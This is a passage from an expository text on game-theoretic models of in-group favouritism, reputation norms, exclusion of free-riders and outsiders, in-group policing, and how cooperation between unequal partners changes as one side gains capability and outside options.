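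Observers in the model use three separate norms, which judge:

- how members of their own group treat insiders;
- how members of their own group treat outsiders;
- how members of another group treat people outside that group.

The first two norms set a member's personal reputation among insiders, and the third sets the whole group's reputation among outsiders. A donor may also follow different rules for insiders and outsiders, for example by discriminating among insiders and refusing all outsiders.

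Masuda tested all 65,536 combinations of donors' rules and observers' norms. Refusing everybody is stable under every norm. Another 588 combinations produce some cooperation and keep out any lone newcomer who behaves differently. Let r be the share of meetings that take place inside the group. All 588 need the same condition for this, br > c. The combinations in which insiders always help each other, and which also withstand a whole group that behaves differently, are of three kinds:

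| | Payoff per round | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation:** everyone helps insiders and outsiders | b − c | 2 | 2 |
| **Partial favouritism:** outsiders get help half the time | (b − c)(1 + r)/2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| **Perfect favouritism:** outsiders never get help | (b − c)r | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The numbers assume b = 3 and c = 1, with each agent acting once as donor and once as recipient per round. Under perfect favouritism, agents cooperate only with their in-group. Partial favouritism appears when observers judge other groups by image scoring or shunning. Under these rules, a group gets a bad reputation when one of its members refuses to help a group that already has one. Bad reputations therefore spread as easily as good ones, and groups have a good reputation only half the time.

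The condition br > c follows from what a member loses by one unjustified refusal. The member saves c immediately, but has a bad reputation the next time it needs help. Only insiders look at personal reputations, so the member loses a benefit of b with probability r. With b = 3 and c = 1, the expected loss is 2.4 at r = 0.8 and 1.2 at r = 0.4, both more than the member saves. The calculation is the same whether or not the groups help each other, because one member can't change how outsiders treat it in either case.

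More contact with outsiders therefore increases the loss from exclusion without making exclusion unstable. As r falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss from perfect favouritism compared with full cooperation triples, from 0.4 to 1.2 per round. Exclusion remains stable until r falls to 1/3, where br equals c, but full cooperation fails at the same point. So no level of contact ends exclusion while preserving universal cooperation. In the model of Gross and colleagues, opening the boundaries did favour universal cooperation, but agents in that model could recognise which individual outsiders had contributed.

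### Why reform from within fails

The groups in Masuda's model are infinitely large, so a single member cannot change its group's reputation. Suppose everyone practises perfect favouritism at r = 0.4, and one member starts to help outsiders. It now loses 1 in the 60% of its turns as donor when it meets an outsider, and outsiders treat it as before. Its payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at best. Persuading the rest of its group to join in wouldn't help either. Other groups refuse all outsiders, including those from groups with a good reputation, so every member of the reformed group would also get a payoff of 0.2.

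Under full cooperation, individuals help outsiders, even though this earns them no credit with outsiders, because members of their own group are watching. These insiders give a bad reputation to any member who refuses to help an outsider from a good group, and that member then gets less help from their own group. Masuda reasons that insiders care because such refusals damage their group's reputation, although the observers in the model simply follow a given norm. If the whole group refused outsiders at r = 0.4, its members would save 0.6 per round in costs but lose 1.8 in help from other groups.

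Full cooperation depends on insiders holding each other accountable for how they treat outsiders. When they do, an agent that gives outsiders no weight will still help them, but only because its own group requires it to.

### The double standard

Under perfect favouritism, insiders who refuse a good insider get a bad reputation, while insiders who refuse a good outsider usually keep a good one. To see how much depends on this difference, Masuda required observers to use the same norm in more than one case:

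| Observers must use one norm for | Cooperation that can be stable |
|---|---|
| **Their own members' treatment of insiders and outsiders** | Full cooperation, partial favouritism |
| **Everyone's treatment of people outside their own group** | Full cooperation, perfect favouritism |
| **Every case** | Full cooperation only |

A single norm that covers every case must be either simple standing or stern judging. Such a norm rules out favouritism but doesn't guarantee cooperation, because refusing everybody is still stable. Favouritism in this model therefore requires a double standard. Since no norm supports both full cooperation and favouritism, Masuda advises against urging people to treat outsiders better unless the norm changes too. Without that change, members who treated outsiders better would do worse, while their own group would still see nothing wrong with refusing outsiders.

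Some experimental evidence supports a double standard. Masuda cites a study in Papua New Guinea in which third parties could punish someone for refusing to help. Groups often punish their own offenders, and these punishers were harsher on a member of their own group if the victim was also a member. But the study's main finding was that people punish more when the victim belongs to their own group, which the model doesn't explain. In another experiment, a painting resembling eyes made people more generous to insiders but not to outsiders. Perhaps people expect their group to care only about how they treat insiders, but this result is rather indirect evidence for that.

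The model also has important limits. In a group of ten, one member's conduct could noticeably affect the group's reputation, which would give a selfish member some reason to help outsiders. Everyone in the model uses the same norms, although groups that seldom talk to each other may well judge differently. Masuda compares payoffs in populations that have already settled down and does not simulate how they got there. Perfect favouritism accounts for 240 of the 270 combinations behind the three kinds of cooperation in the payoff table, but this count reflects how many ways there are to write norms that permit it and does not measure how often real populations would end up there.

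### When groups don't share what they know

Nakamura and Masuda show that a weaker kind of favouritism can arise without a double standard. Their players are discriminators who ignore group membership, and observers judge everyone by the same norm. The population is divided into several groups of equal size, each with a single observer who assigns reputations to everyone and shares them only with that group. Observers occasionally make mistakes, independently of each other, so two groups can disagree about the same person.

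With 1% mistakes and 40% of meetings inside the group, the results depend heavily on the norm:

| Norm | Insiders get help | Outsiders get help |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple standing** | 99% of the time | about 96.5% |
| **Stern judging** | 99% of the time | about 50% |

Stern judging does so much damage because one disagreement between groups leads to another. Suppose groups A and B disagree about a recipient, and the donor is from A. The donor acts on A's opinion, so A approves and B disapproves. The groups now disagree about the donor too. If they agree about the recipient, they also agree about the donor. Only mistakes interrupt this pattern, and a mistake can turn agreement into disagreement as easily as the reverse. In the long run, a group's opinion of outsiders is no more accurate than a coin toss, however rare the mistakes are.

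Under simple standing, disagreements tend to die out because helping is always judged good. If A considers a recipient good and B considers them bad, the donor from A helps and B still approves. B disapproves only in the opposite case, when A's donor refuses to help someone B considers good.

Simple standing looks preferable on these figures, but it is less secure. Discriminators sometimes lose their good reputation by refusing people whom other groups like, while agents who help everybody do not. At b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.4, unconditional helpers therefore earn about 0.02 more per round and can spread, though they cannot at r = 0.8. This need not cause a collapse, since Nakamura and Masuda note that discriminators and unconditional helpers often coexist in related models. But unconditional helpers leave the population open to free-riders, as they did in the repeated game. Stern judging keeps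 out both free-riders and unconditional helpers at these values, but denies outsiders half the help they could have had.

These results qualify the finding about double standards. In Masuda's earlier model, everyone knows every group's reputation, so groups never disagree about it. When groups don't share information, people who apply the same norm to everyone can still refuse to cooperate with outsiders half the time. Complete exclusion still requires a rule that treats outsiders differently.

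### More groups, more disagreement

Kessinger and colleagues study the same kind of division in a population with any number of "gossip groups". Members of a group share the same opinion of each player, but opinions may differ between groups. Everyone plays donation games with everyone else. Some players always help, some never do and some discriminate by reputation, and players tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. Kessinger and colleagues find that dividing information among groups tends to destabilise cooperation, even if every group uses the same norm. The damage grows rapidly with the number of groups, but is smaller if people prefer to interact with members of their own group.

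The formulas in Nakamura and Masuda give an idea of the size of the effect. With M equal groups that meet at random, discriminators who use stern judging can keep out free-riders only if b/c is greater than (M + 1)/2. A preference for insiders relaxes the requirement:

| Number of groups | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed if meetings are random | Ratio needed if 40% of meetings are inside the group |
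|---|---|---|
| **5** | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| **10** | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| **20** | 10.5 | 2.4 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, five groups that mix at random are too many for cooperation to survive. If people have 40% of their meetings with insiders, cooperation can survive with any number of groups, because the required ratio of b to c never rises above 2.5. Keeping to one's own group protects cooperation when groups don't exchange information, so increasing contact between groups could weaken it unless they can also learn about each other's members. Two companies' purchasing agents, for instance, would benefit from sharing payment records before they start dealing with each other's suppliers.

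Gossip groups may also compete for members. Kessinger and colleagues let players move to whichever group earns more, with two groups of discriminators that may use different norms. Write g₁₂ for the share of group 1's members whom group 2 considers good, and so on. When the groups are equal in size, group 1 grows if

**(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.**

The first term compares how much each group gains from helping its own members. The second compares how much help each group gives the other. The second has the larger weight because when group 2 helps group 1, group 1 gains b and group 2 loses c, and both changes widen the gap between them.

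In a made-up example, suppose both groups consider 95% of their own members good, group 2 considers 90% of group 1's members good, and group 1 considers only 60% of group 2's members good. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so group 1 grows. Withholding help from outsiders benefits a group as long as the outsiders still help its members, much as it did at the borders between clusters on Hammond and Axelrod's grid.

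This helps explain why Kessinger and colleagues find stern judging to be the strongest competitor among the four norms, and why a group that uses it can start as a minority and take over. The norm becomes even stronger when people prefer to meet insiders. Once everyone has joined the same gossip group, there are no outsiders left to exclude. Nobody disagrees about reputations, so stern judging can support cooperation throughout the population.

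Nakamura and Masuda compare groups that use stern judging with groups that use simple standing and find a less one-sided result. At b/c = 2, the stern-judging groups always earn more. At b/c = 6, they earn more only if they are already common enough, so either norm can persist once most groups have adopted it.

### Stereotypes based on experience

The models so far depend on gossip or some central record. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, model people who judge outsiders by their own experience of the outsiders' group. A player deals with n members of a group and remembers the number, k, who helped it in the last round. It then helps any member of that group with probability a + s(k/n), where a is its willingness to help a group that gave it nothing and s is how strongly it responds to the group's behaviour. Players copy the rules of those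 who earn more and occasionally try new ones.

Large groups are a problem because the response to a free-rider falls on everyone in its group. For example, players with a = 0 and s = 1 match the group's average. If one member out of ten defects, each of the ten has a 90% chance of getting help in the next round, including the nine who cooperated. If one out of a hundred defects, the chance is 99%, so defecting has almost no effect on the defector's own prospects. It would have no effect in Masuda's infinite groups.

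Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype positive if people help members of the group more often than not. In their model, the population alternates between long periods of cooperation and long periods of defection, so the average over time matters. When the benefit of help is 20 times the cost, stereotypes stay positive as long as people deal with no more than about 50 members of each group. When the benefit is 5 times the cost, the limit is about 10, and it should be lower at the ratio of 3 used elsewhere in these examples. The group itself may be much larger, because only the members people deal with count.

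People can also cooperate with a group while being too pessimistic about it. Stewart and Raihani call a player's rule pessimistic if the player helps less often than the group does, averaged over everything the group might do. The rules are only slightly optimistic during periods of cooperation but very pessimistic during periods of defection, so the average rule can be pessimistic even if cooperation prevails three-quarters of the time.

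Players may also remember some people as individuals and treat each one according to that person's behaviour. This takes more memory than remembering group averages. When memory requires more resources, players know fewer people individually and sort the rest into fewer, larger groups. Greater benefits from cooperation have a similar effect, because they make cooperation with large groups easier to sustain, so players have less need to know people individually.

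This can backfire when conditions worsen. Stewart and Raihani let a population adapt to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, then cut the ratio to 2.5 while people kept using the same groupings. At intermediate memory costs, stereotypes turned from positive to negative, even though outsiders had not become less trustworthy by nature and no group had started to dislike another. The old groupings were too coarse to sustain cooperation at the lower ratio, although the population might recover if people learned to make finer distinctions.

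Stewart and Raihani report that stereotypes become less positive when people rely on the average experience of the whole population rather than their own. Information from others therefore doesn't necessarily improve how outsiders are treated if it describes them only as a group.

### Whether agents learn to cooperate

Sometimes people can see both an individual's reputation and their group. Airbnb hosts, for example, see guests' ratings, names and pictures, and accept guests with distinctively African American names less often, as Smit and Santos (2024) note in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*. The paper models a population with a 90% majority and a 10% minority. Everyone knows everyone's reputation, and observers may use different norms to judge interactions within a group and interactions across groups.

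Smit and Santos first checked which combinations of norms and strategies are stable when the benefit of receiving help is b = 5 and the cost of giving it is c = 1. If the majority refuses everybody, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members. The majority can still sustain cooperation among its own members if the minority refuses everybody. A simple calculation shows why. When only the minority helps anyone, a good reputation brings help in just 10% of encounters, so it is worth 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, less than the cost of 1. When only the majority helps, a majority member's good reputation is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. By this reckoning, the minority could cooperate alone only if b/c were above 10. This is consistent with Smit and Santos's report that the number of stable combinations stays the same for ratios from 1.2 to 10.

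In Masuda's model, a double standard need not lead to unequal treatment. Observers can judge dealings within groups by stern judging and dealings across groups by simple standing, or the reverse, and still support nearly full cooperation with equal payoffs. Both norms condemn refusing to help a good recipient from either group. The harmful double standards are those that excuse refusing to help a good recipient who is an outsider.

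Smit and Santos then tested whether simple learning programs would find the cooperative strategies. They simulated 45 majority agents and 5 minority agents for 250,000 interactions, and repeated this 50 times for each pair of norms. Each agent estimated from experience what it earned by helping and by refusing, with separate estimates for good insiders, bad insiders, good outsiders and bad outsiders. When it received help, it credited its own most recent action as a donor. The benefit was ten times the cost. Fairness is the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equality:

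| Norm within groups / across groups | Cooperation in theory | Cooperation among learners | Fairness among learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging / stern judging** | 97.1% | 65.2% | 0.91 |
| **Stern judging / shunning** | 96.5% | 71.8% | 0.73 |
| **Simple standing / simple standing** | 97.1% | 9.0% | 0.74 |
| **Shunning / shunning** | 33.2% | 11.8% | 0.92 |
| **Image scoring / image scoring** | 0% | 10.0% | 0.71 |

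Stern judging and simple standing are equally good in theory, but learners cooperated seven times as often under stern judging. A norm that can sustain cooperation is of little use if agents rarely learn to cooperate under it. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict norm. They suggest that part of the gap between theory and learning may arise because reputations and strategies change at the same time during learning, whereas in the stability analysis reputations settle before anyone tries a new strategy.

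A double standard of stern judging within groups and shunning across them produced the most cooperation in the table. It also produced a larger gap between the groups' payoffs than stern judging alone, so a designer who looked only at the overall cooperation rate would choose the less equal arrangement.

Stern judging also looks much better here than in the model of Nakamura and Masuda, where outsiders lost half of their help under it. The main difference is that reputations are now public, so groups cannot disagree about them. A strict norm seems to help agents learn to cooperate, but they need shared information to keep small mistakes from leading to exclusion. Nobody has yet shown in these models that learners with separate records would do as well, so the 65% figure should not be applied to them.

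Stern judging also does not work from every starting point. At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, the learners often failed to reach cooperation unless some of them started with a strategy of helping anyone with a good reputation, regardless of group membership. Smit and Santos therefore suggest adding such agents to a population. Without them, learners may refuse to help so often early on that a good reputation brings too little help to be worth having.

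## How does expelling wrongdoers differ from excluding outsiders?

Refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is *conditional exclusion*, a response to what that person did. *Categorical exclusion* shuts an agent out because of its group, whatever it did. The two give the excluded agent very different reasons to behave well or badly.

### Why excluders gain

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) compares two ways of dealing with free-riders. Players from a large population meet in random groups of n. Each can pay c into a common pot, which grows by a factor F before the group shares it equally. *Punishers* and *excluders* both contribute, but punishers also pay to fine each free-rider, while excluders pay to shut each free-rider out before the group shares the pot.

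Take n = 5, F = 3 and c = 1, and suppose one contributor meets four free-riders. The pot holds 3. Fining or excluding costs the contributor 0.03 per free-rider, the fine is 0.5, and exclusion always succeeds:

| The contributor | Contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Does nothing** | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Fines the free-riders** | −0.4 − 0.12 = −0.52 | 0.1 |
| **Excludes the free-riders** | 3 − 1 − 0.12 = 1.88 | 0 |

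Most free-riders never meet a contributor and earn 0. A rare punisher earns less than 0 and dies out, while a rare excluder earns much more and spreads, because it doesn't have to share the pot with the free-riders it excludes. Excluders can spread this way even without kinship, reputation or repeated meetings.

A lone excluder gains only if excluding each free-rider costs it less than (F − 1)c/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here. At a higher cost, excluders can still take over if enough of them are present at the start. At a cost of 0.8, they must initially make up more than 37.5% of a population that otherwise consists of free-riders. A lone excluder also has to remove most of the free-riders it meets. If it removes only one of the four, its share of the pot is 0.75, less than the 1 it contributed.

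Once excluders are common, exclusion can deter free-riding even if each excluder rarely succeeds. A lone free-rider among four excluders gets a payoff of 2.4 if it escapes exclusion, compared with 2 if it contributes, so it gains by free-riding only if it escapes more than 83% of the time. Because all four try to exclude it, each needs to succeed only about 4.5% of the time to remove this gain. Exclusion is harder to establish when excluders are rare. With the same payoffs, a lone excluder who succeeds half the time gains only if exclusion costs less than about 0.04 per free-rider.

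Punishment also has a well-known weakness in that some contributors leave the punishing to others. These contributors earn more than punishers whenever free-riders appear, so punishers decline until too few remain to deter anyone. Excluders face the same problem within any one group, but each excluder keeps its own group free of free-riders. Contributors who never exclude sometimes land in a group without one and lose part of the pot. At a cost of 0.03, the two types balance when about 63% of the population are excluders, and occasional new free-riders push the population towards that mix.

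These results require a benefit that is worth more to each person when fewer people share it. Street lighting does not meet this condition, because shutting one person out would not make the lamps brighter for the neighbours. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that detecting free-riders costs little or nothing. If excluders have to pay for monitoring even when nobody free-rides, other contributors outcompete them and full cooperation stops being stable.

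### Timing, mistakes and neighbours

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, add a monitoring cost and let the same five players meet for ten rounds on average. Excluders pay 0.1 for monitoring and 0.4 for each free-rider they expel, and expelled players miss all later rounds. If expulsion comes in round 8 or earlier, the population cycles. Excluders displace free-riders, contributors who save the monitoring cost displace excluders, and free-riders then return. Cooperation is highest when expulsion is immediate. From round 9 on, free-riders have already taken so much by the time they are expelled that everyone ends up free-riding. (A lone excluder among free-riders earns 1.5 in total by expelling them in round 8, but loses 0.9 if it waits until round 9.)

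Mistakes in identifying offenders can have an odd effect. In Liu and Chen (2022), in *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions*, a randomly chosen organiser decides after the first round who may stay, and recognises each cooperator with probability p. With five players and five rounds on average, the model's formula gives these long-run shares of cooperators:

| Chance of recognising a cooperator | Cooperators in the population |
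|---|---|
| **0** | 36% |
| **0.1** | 30% |
| **0.6** | 71% |
| **0.8** | 100% |

An organiser who recognises nobody continues alone, so free-riders have no one to exploit. Slightly better recognition lets in a few cooperators, but also some free-riders who exploit them. A small improvement in very poor screening can therefore reduce cooperation, although a large improvement increases it greatly.

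Exclusion can also survive at a very high cost if excluders have ordinary contributors as neighbours. *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2017) models players on a grid where each contribution of 1 grows to 3.8. Excluders alone can eliminate free-riders if excluding four at once costs them less than about 6.7. With ordinary contributors on the grid too, the limit rises to about 9.4, more than three times the 2.8 that an excluder earns from a group without free-riders. The contributors do most of the competing with free-riders at the border, where an excluder just behind them protects their earnings while facing fewer free-riders itself. This would not work if players met at random instead of having fixed neighbours.

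### Refusing outsiders whatever they do

In all of these models, a free-rider can avoid exclusion by contributing, but an outsider that faces categorical exclusion gets the same treatment however it behaves, like a player whose partner always defects. If it cares only about its own payoff, it does best to behave badly, because behaving well would only reduce that payoff.

Suppose members of a group in the donation game help an outsider with probability g if the outsider helped last time and with probability h otherwise. Helping is worthwhile for the outsider if δ(g − h)b ≥ c. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, the gap between g and h must be at least two thirds. A group that helps well-behaved outsiders 70% of the time and never helps others therefore gives outsiders enough reason to behave well. Helping well-behaved outsiders every time and others half the time is more generous to both, but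 the gap of one half is too small to make helping worthwhile for them.

A group that helps all outsiders unconditionally creates no gap either, which is why the universal cooperators on Hammond and Axelrod's grid were easy to exploit. The gap is also absent when a group's opinion of each outsider is no better than random, as under stern judging in Nakamura and Masuda's model.

Categorical exclusion removes the prospect of future cooperation as a reason for outsiders to behave well, and in many dealings between groups this may be the only reason available. In other cases, outsiders may still behave well. An outsider with a large enough stake in the group's success will help it anyway. One who gets nothing for good behaviour may still avoid theft if the group can fine or attack thieves. And if well-behaved outsiders can eventually join the group, they have something to gain.

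A willingness to expel free-riders can lead to the exclusion of people who contribute. If all five members of a group contribute, the pot holds 15 and each gets 3. If four of them shut out the fifth after he has paid in, they get 3.75 each, minus the cost of excluding him. He will presumably stop contributing, but the remaining four can still earn 3 each from their own contributions, so the prospect of losing his does not deter them. In the donation game, the prospect of losing a cooperative partner would deter them, because a member who shuts one out loses 2 in every later meeting.

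Sasaki and Uchida tested a milder version in preliminary simulations, with excluders who also shut out contributors for not helping to exclude free-riders. Ordinary excluders and contributors often displaced these stricter excluders. That is mildly reassuring, but the simulations had no groups, so they don't show what would happen to contributors whom everyone could recognise as outsiders.

### When outsiders all look alike

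A group can't respond to each outsider's behaviour if it can't tell outsiders apart. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled this problem with two ethnic groups whose members know the past conduct of people in their own group but can't identify individuals in the other. They described two ways cooperation between the groups could last.

In a *spiral equilibrium*, people expect a dispute between two individuals to spread quickly to everyone else. One offence ends dealings between the groups, and fear of this keeps members honest. Under *in-group policing*, people ignore offences by members of the other group and keep trading, because they expect the offender's own group to identify and punish him.

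We can use the donation game to work out the conditions for each. This calculation is new, not Fearon and Laitin's, and it uses simple punishments. Suppose each member meets one person per round, an insider in a share r of rounds and an outsider in the rest.

- **Spiral.** A member who cheats an outsider saves c. If this ends all dealings between the groups permanently, he then loses b − c in every round in which he would have met an outsider. He stays honest if δ ≥ c/(c + (1 − r)(b − c)).
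- **Policing.** The offender has to spend the next round making amends, by helping any insider he meets and getting nothing back. If he refuses to help, or cheats again, he owes another round. Making amends loses him b with probability r, so he stays honest if δ ≥ c/(rb).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the patience needed depends heavily on how often the groups meet:

| Meetings inside the group | Spiral | Policing |
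|---|---|---|
| **90%** | δ ≥ 0.83 | δ ≥ 0.37 |
| **80%** | δ ≥ 0.71 | δ ≥ 0.42 |
| **50%** | δ ≥ 0.50 | δ ≥ 0.67 |
| **40%** | δ ≥ 0.45 | δ ≥ 0.83 |

Policing works best when people deal mostly with their own group, since insiders then have more to withhold from a wrongdoer. More contact between two groups could therefore weaken this safeguard, but it could also strengthen another, the fear of a spiral, which works best when the groups meet often.

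Spirals are much more vulnerable to error. Suppose each group has 50 members, 80% of meetings are inside the group, and δ = 0.8. There are then about ten meetings between the groups in each round. If 1% of these lead to a false report of cheating, all dealings will end after about ten rounds on average.

The groups could agree to resume trading after a break. Without false reports, a break of five rounds would be enough to deter cheating. With false reports, it has to last 13 rounds, because frequent interruptions leave a would-be cheat with less trade to lose. The groups would then spend more than half their time not trading. Under policing, one person would lose 2.4 on average from the same false report, and everyone else would carry on as before.

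Policing has a different weakness, because it fails if members can cheat outsiders without their own group finding out. When δ = 0.5 and 80% of meetings are inside the group, insiders have to catch at least five out of six offences. This may be difficult when the victim can't identify the member responsible.

Fearon and Laitin offered a range of historical examples as evidence that both arrangements exist and behave roughly as the theory predicts. Such examples are good evidence that groups can keep the peace in either way, but weaker evidence of how often they do so or whether policing was the reason a particular peace lasted.

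### Why a selfish group might police its members

A group doesn't need to care about outsiders to punish members who cheat them. In the same group of 50, with 80% of meetings inside the group but a δ of 0.5, fear of a spiral is too weak to keep members honest, since that requires a δ of at least 0.71. Without policing, members would cheat outsiders until the other group stopped dealing with them. Each member would then lose 0.4 per round, or 20 for the group. Requiring one offender to make amends reduces the group's total earnings only once, by 1.6.

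Individual members have no reason to spare the offender either, since an insider who takes his help and gives nothing back earns 3 instead of 2. The insiders in Masuda's model did something similar when they gave a bad reputation to members who refused to help good outsiders. A company might likewise correct a purchasing agent that cheats suppliers simply because it wants the suppliers to keep delivering.

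This reasoning depends on how the other group responds. The other group has to overlook single offences to avoid a spiral of retaliation, but if it kept trading however often the first group's members cheated, the first group would have little to gain from policing them. If the other group practises categorical exclusion, its members will refuse to deal whatever happens. The 20 per round is then already lost, so a first group that cares only about itself has no reason to stop its members from cheating the other group.

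## What happens when one side becomes more capable than the other?

The threat to stop dealing with an agent works only if the agent would be worse off without the dealings. An agent that becomes more capable may find other ways to get what its partner supplies, or may no longer fear retaliation. It may also have more to offer its partner and more use for what it receives. A small extension of the earlier repeated game shows how these changes combine.

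### The outside option

The calculation below is original and again uses the donation game with a threat of permanent defection. It assumes a strong agent that gives no weight to its weaker partner's welfare. If cooperation ends, the strong agent earns its outside option, o, in every later round, and the partner can do it harm worth h per round.

1. Cooperating forever is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) to the agent.
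2. Defecting brings b at once and o − h in every later round, for a total of b + δ(o − h)/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if **δ ≥ c/(b − o + h)**.

With b = 3, c = 1 and a partner that can do no harm (h = 0), the agent needs this much patience:

| Outside option o | Patience needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | δ ≥ 0.33 |
| 1 | δ ≥ 0.50 |
| 1.5 | δ ≥ 0.67 |
| 2 or more | no δ below 1 is enough |

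When o is 2 or more, the agent can earn at least as much elsewhere as it gets from its partner, so defecting saves it 1 and loses it nothing later.

A partner that can harm the agent may still be able to keep it cooperating. When the outside option o is 2, harm of 1 per round brings the threshold back down to 0.5. But the threat has to cover leaving as well as cheating, since an agent with an outside option above 2 could otherwise leave without cheating. The partner also has to be willing to carry out the threat, which is doubtful if retaliating would leave the partner worse off and wouldn't bring the trade back.

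The stronger agent could also keep cooperating on terms that favor it more. In an earlier example, the outsider cooperated in every round and the insider in only two out of five, which gave the insider 2.6 per round and the outsider 0.2. An agent with an outside option of 2.5 would refuse an equal exchange but might accept this one. If its outside option is above about 2.67, no such split can satisfy the agent and still leave the partner better off than having no dealings at all. An agent that can harm its partner can demand even better terms, because the partner may help for nothing to avoid punishment, so cooperation may continue after one side becomes much stronger, but in a form closer to tribute.

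### Coupling against capability

Closer coupling can raise b, if the agent comes to rely more on what its partner supplies, or h, if more of the agent's operations are within the partner's reach. Capability can raise o, lower h or raise b, and it may also reduce what the agent gives up to help. Starting from an outside option of 1.5, single changes have these effects:

| Change | Patience needed |
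|---|---|
| **None** (b = 3, c = 1, o = 1.5, h = 0) | δ ≥ 0.67 |
| **Coupling raises b to 4** | δ ≥ 0.40 |
| **Coupling raises h to 1** | δ ≥ 0.40 |
| **Capability raises o to 1.9** | δ ≥ 0.91 |
| **Capability lowers c to 0.5** | δ ≥ 0.33 |
| **Capability raises b to 4 and o to 3** | no δ below 1 is enough |

The last row shows that an upgrade can make a partner more useful and still make cooperation harder to sustain. A better purchasing agent might turn a supplier's parts into a more valuable product, which raises b by 1, and also find substitutes for those parts, which raises o by 1.5. If c stays the same, cooperation becomes harder to sustain whenever o rises by more than b and h do together.

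It also matters whose dependence grows. As before, each side's threshold contains only its own terms, so making the weaker side more dependent gives the stronger side no new reason to cooperate. (One-way links between networks did little for cooperation in the simulations by Wang and colleagues either.)

### Unequal partners who cannot leave

Inequality can weaken a threat even if neither side has an alternative to dealing with the other. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies repeated public goods games in which players differ in their *endowment*, the income they receive each round, and in their *productivity*, the factor that multiplies their contributions to a common pot. All players share the pot equally.

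For two players, full contributions can be an equilibrium only if each player i, facing a partner j, satisfies δ × rⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2) × eᵢ, where e is endowment, r is productivity and δ is patience. The left side is what the player would lose in the next round if the partner stopped contributing, weighted by patience. The right side is what the player saves now by keeping its own endowment. If both have a productivity of 1.6 and one holds more than 80% of the total endowment, full contributions can't be an equilibrium however patient the players are, because the richer player would save more by keeping its endowment than it would lose if the poorer one stopped contributing.

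If the players differ in productivity, however, some inequality of endowment can help. Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations in an experiment, and their condition gives a threshold for each:

| Endowments | Productivities | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | δ ≥ 0.25 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | δ ≥ 0.75 |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | δ ≥ 0.37 |
| 75 and 25 (aligned) | 1.9 and 1.3 | δ ≥ 0.23 |
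| 25 and 75 (misaligned) | 1.9 and 1.3 | no δ below 1 is enough |

With equal endowments, the less productive player is more tempted to free-ride because it gets back only 0.65 of each unit it contributes, while the more productive player gets back 0.95. Giving the less productive player a smaller share of the money reduces this temptation, because it has less to withhold, and leaves more for the player whose contributions grow more. Full contributions therefore create a surplus of 75 when the richer player is also the more productive one, 60 with equal endowments, and 45 when the richer player is the less productive one. In that last case, the richer player would end up with 72.5 if both contributed everything, less than the 75 it could keep by contributing nothing.

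Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs completed the game. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus of the five treatments and much higher contributions than misaligned inequality, under which cooperation quickly broke down. When the inequalities were aligned, most richer players contributed the same share of their endowment as their partners, which could mean giving three times as much money. When they were misaligned, richer players often contributed only the same amount as their partners.

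These results suggest that cooperation does not require equals. A strong player can have good reason to cooperate with a weak one if the weak player's contributions are worth more to it than what it gives up. But the participants could not change partners or attack each other, so the experiment shows only how inequality affects a relationship that neither side can leave. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) let people with different endowments and productivities choose their partners, and found that cooperation under these conditions can widen the gap between rich and poor.

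In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that the rules of justice would not apply, because those rules depend on being useful to both sides.

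In the terms used here, these creatures have h = 0 and little to trade, so no threshold for δ protects them, but a positive welfare weight still could. A patient agent with an outside option of 2.5 would stay with a partner if it valued each unit of the partner's payoff at more than a quarter of a unit of its own, since 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. An agent with an exclusionary objective gives the partner's payoff no weight, so it would leave.

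### When the end of dependence is in sight

The threshold assumes that o is constant. Suppose it starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 every round as the agent learns to do without its partner, with b = 3, c = 1, h = 0 and δ = 0.5. If both sides know this schedule, cooperation can fail from the start, even though putting each round's value of o into the formula suggests that it would last through round 11, when o reaches 1. The agent will defect in round 21, when o reaches 2 and it no longer has anything to lose. Cooperation then unravels back to round 1, as in any game with a known last round, although here the end comes from the agent's growing capability.

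Before discounting, the partner loses 40 and the agent loses 21 over the first 20 rounds. Both would have preferred cooperation during those rounds, and neither has become hostile.

Foresight therefore has a different effect here than when o is constant. A partner that looks only a round or two ahead would cooperate until almost the end. The agent would gain by cooperating with it until then, and would cheat it at the end. Even so, the shortsighted pair would do much better than the farsighted one.

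A partner that can still harm the agent after the agent becomes independent can prevent cooperation from unravelling. At δ = 0.5, the threat of losing at least 1 per round for cheating outweighs the one unit the agent would gain by cheating. The agent can still leave when its outside option becomes better, but it has a reason to deal honestly until then.

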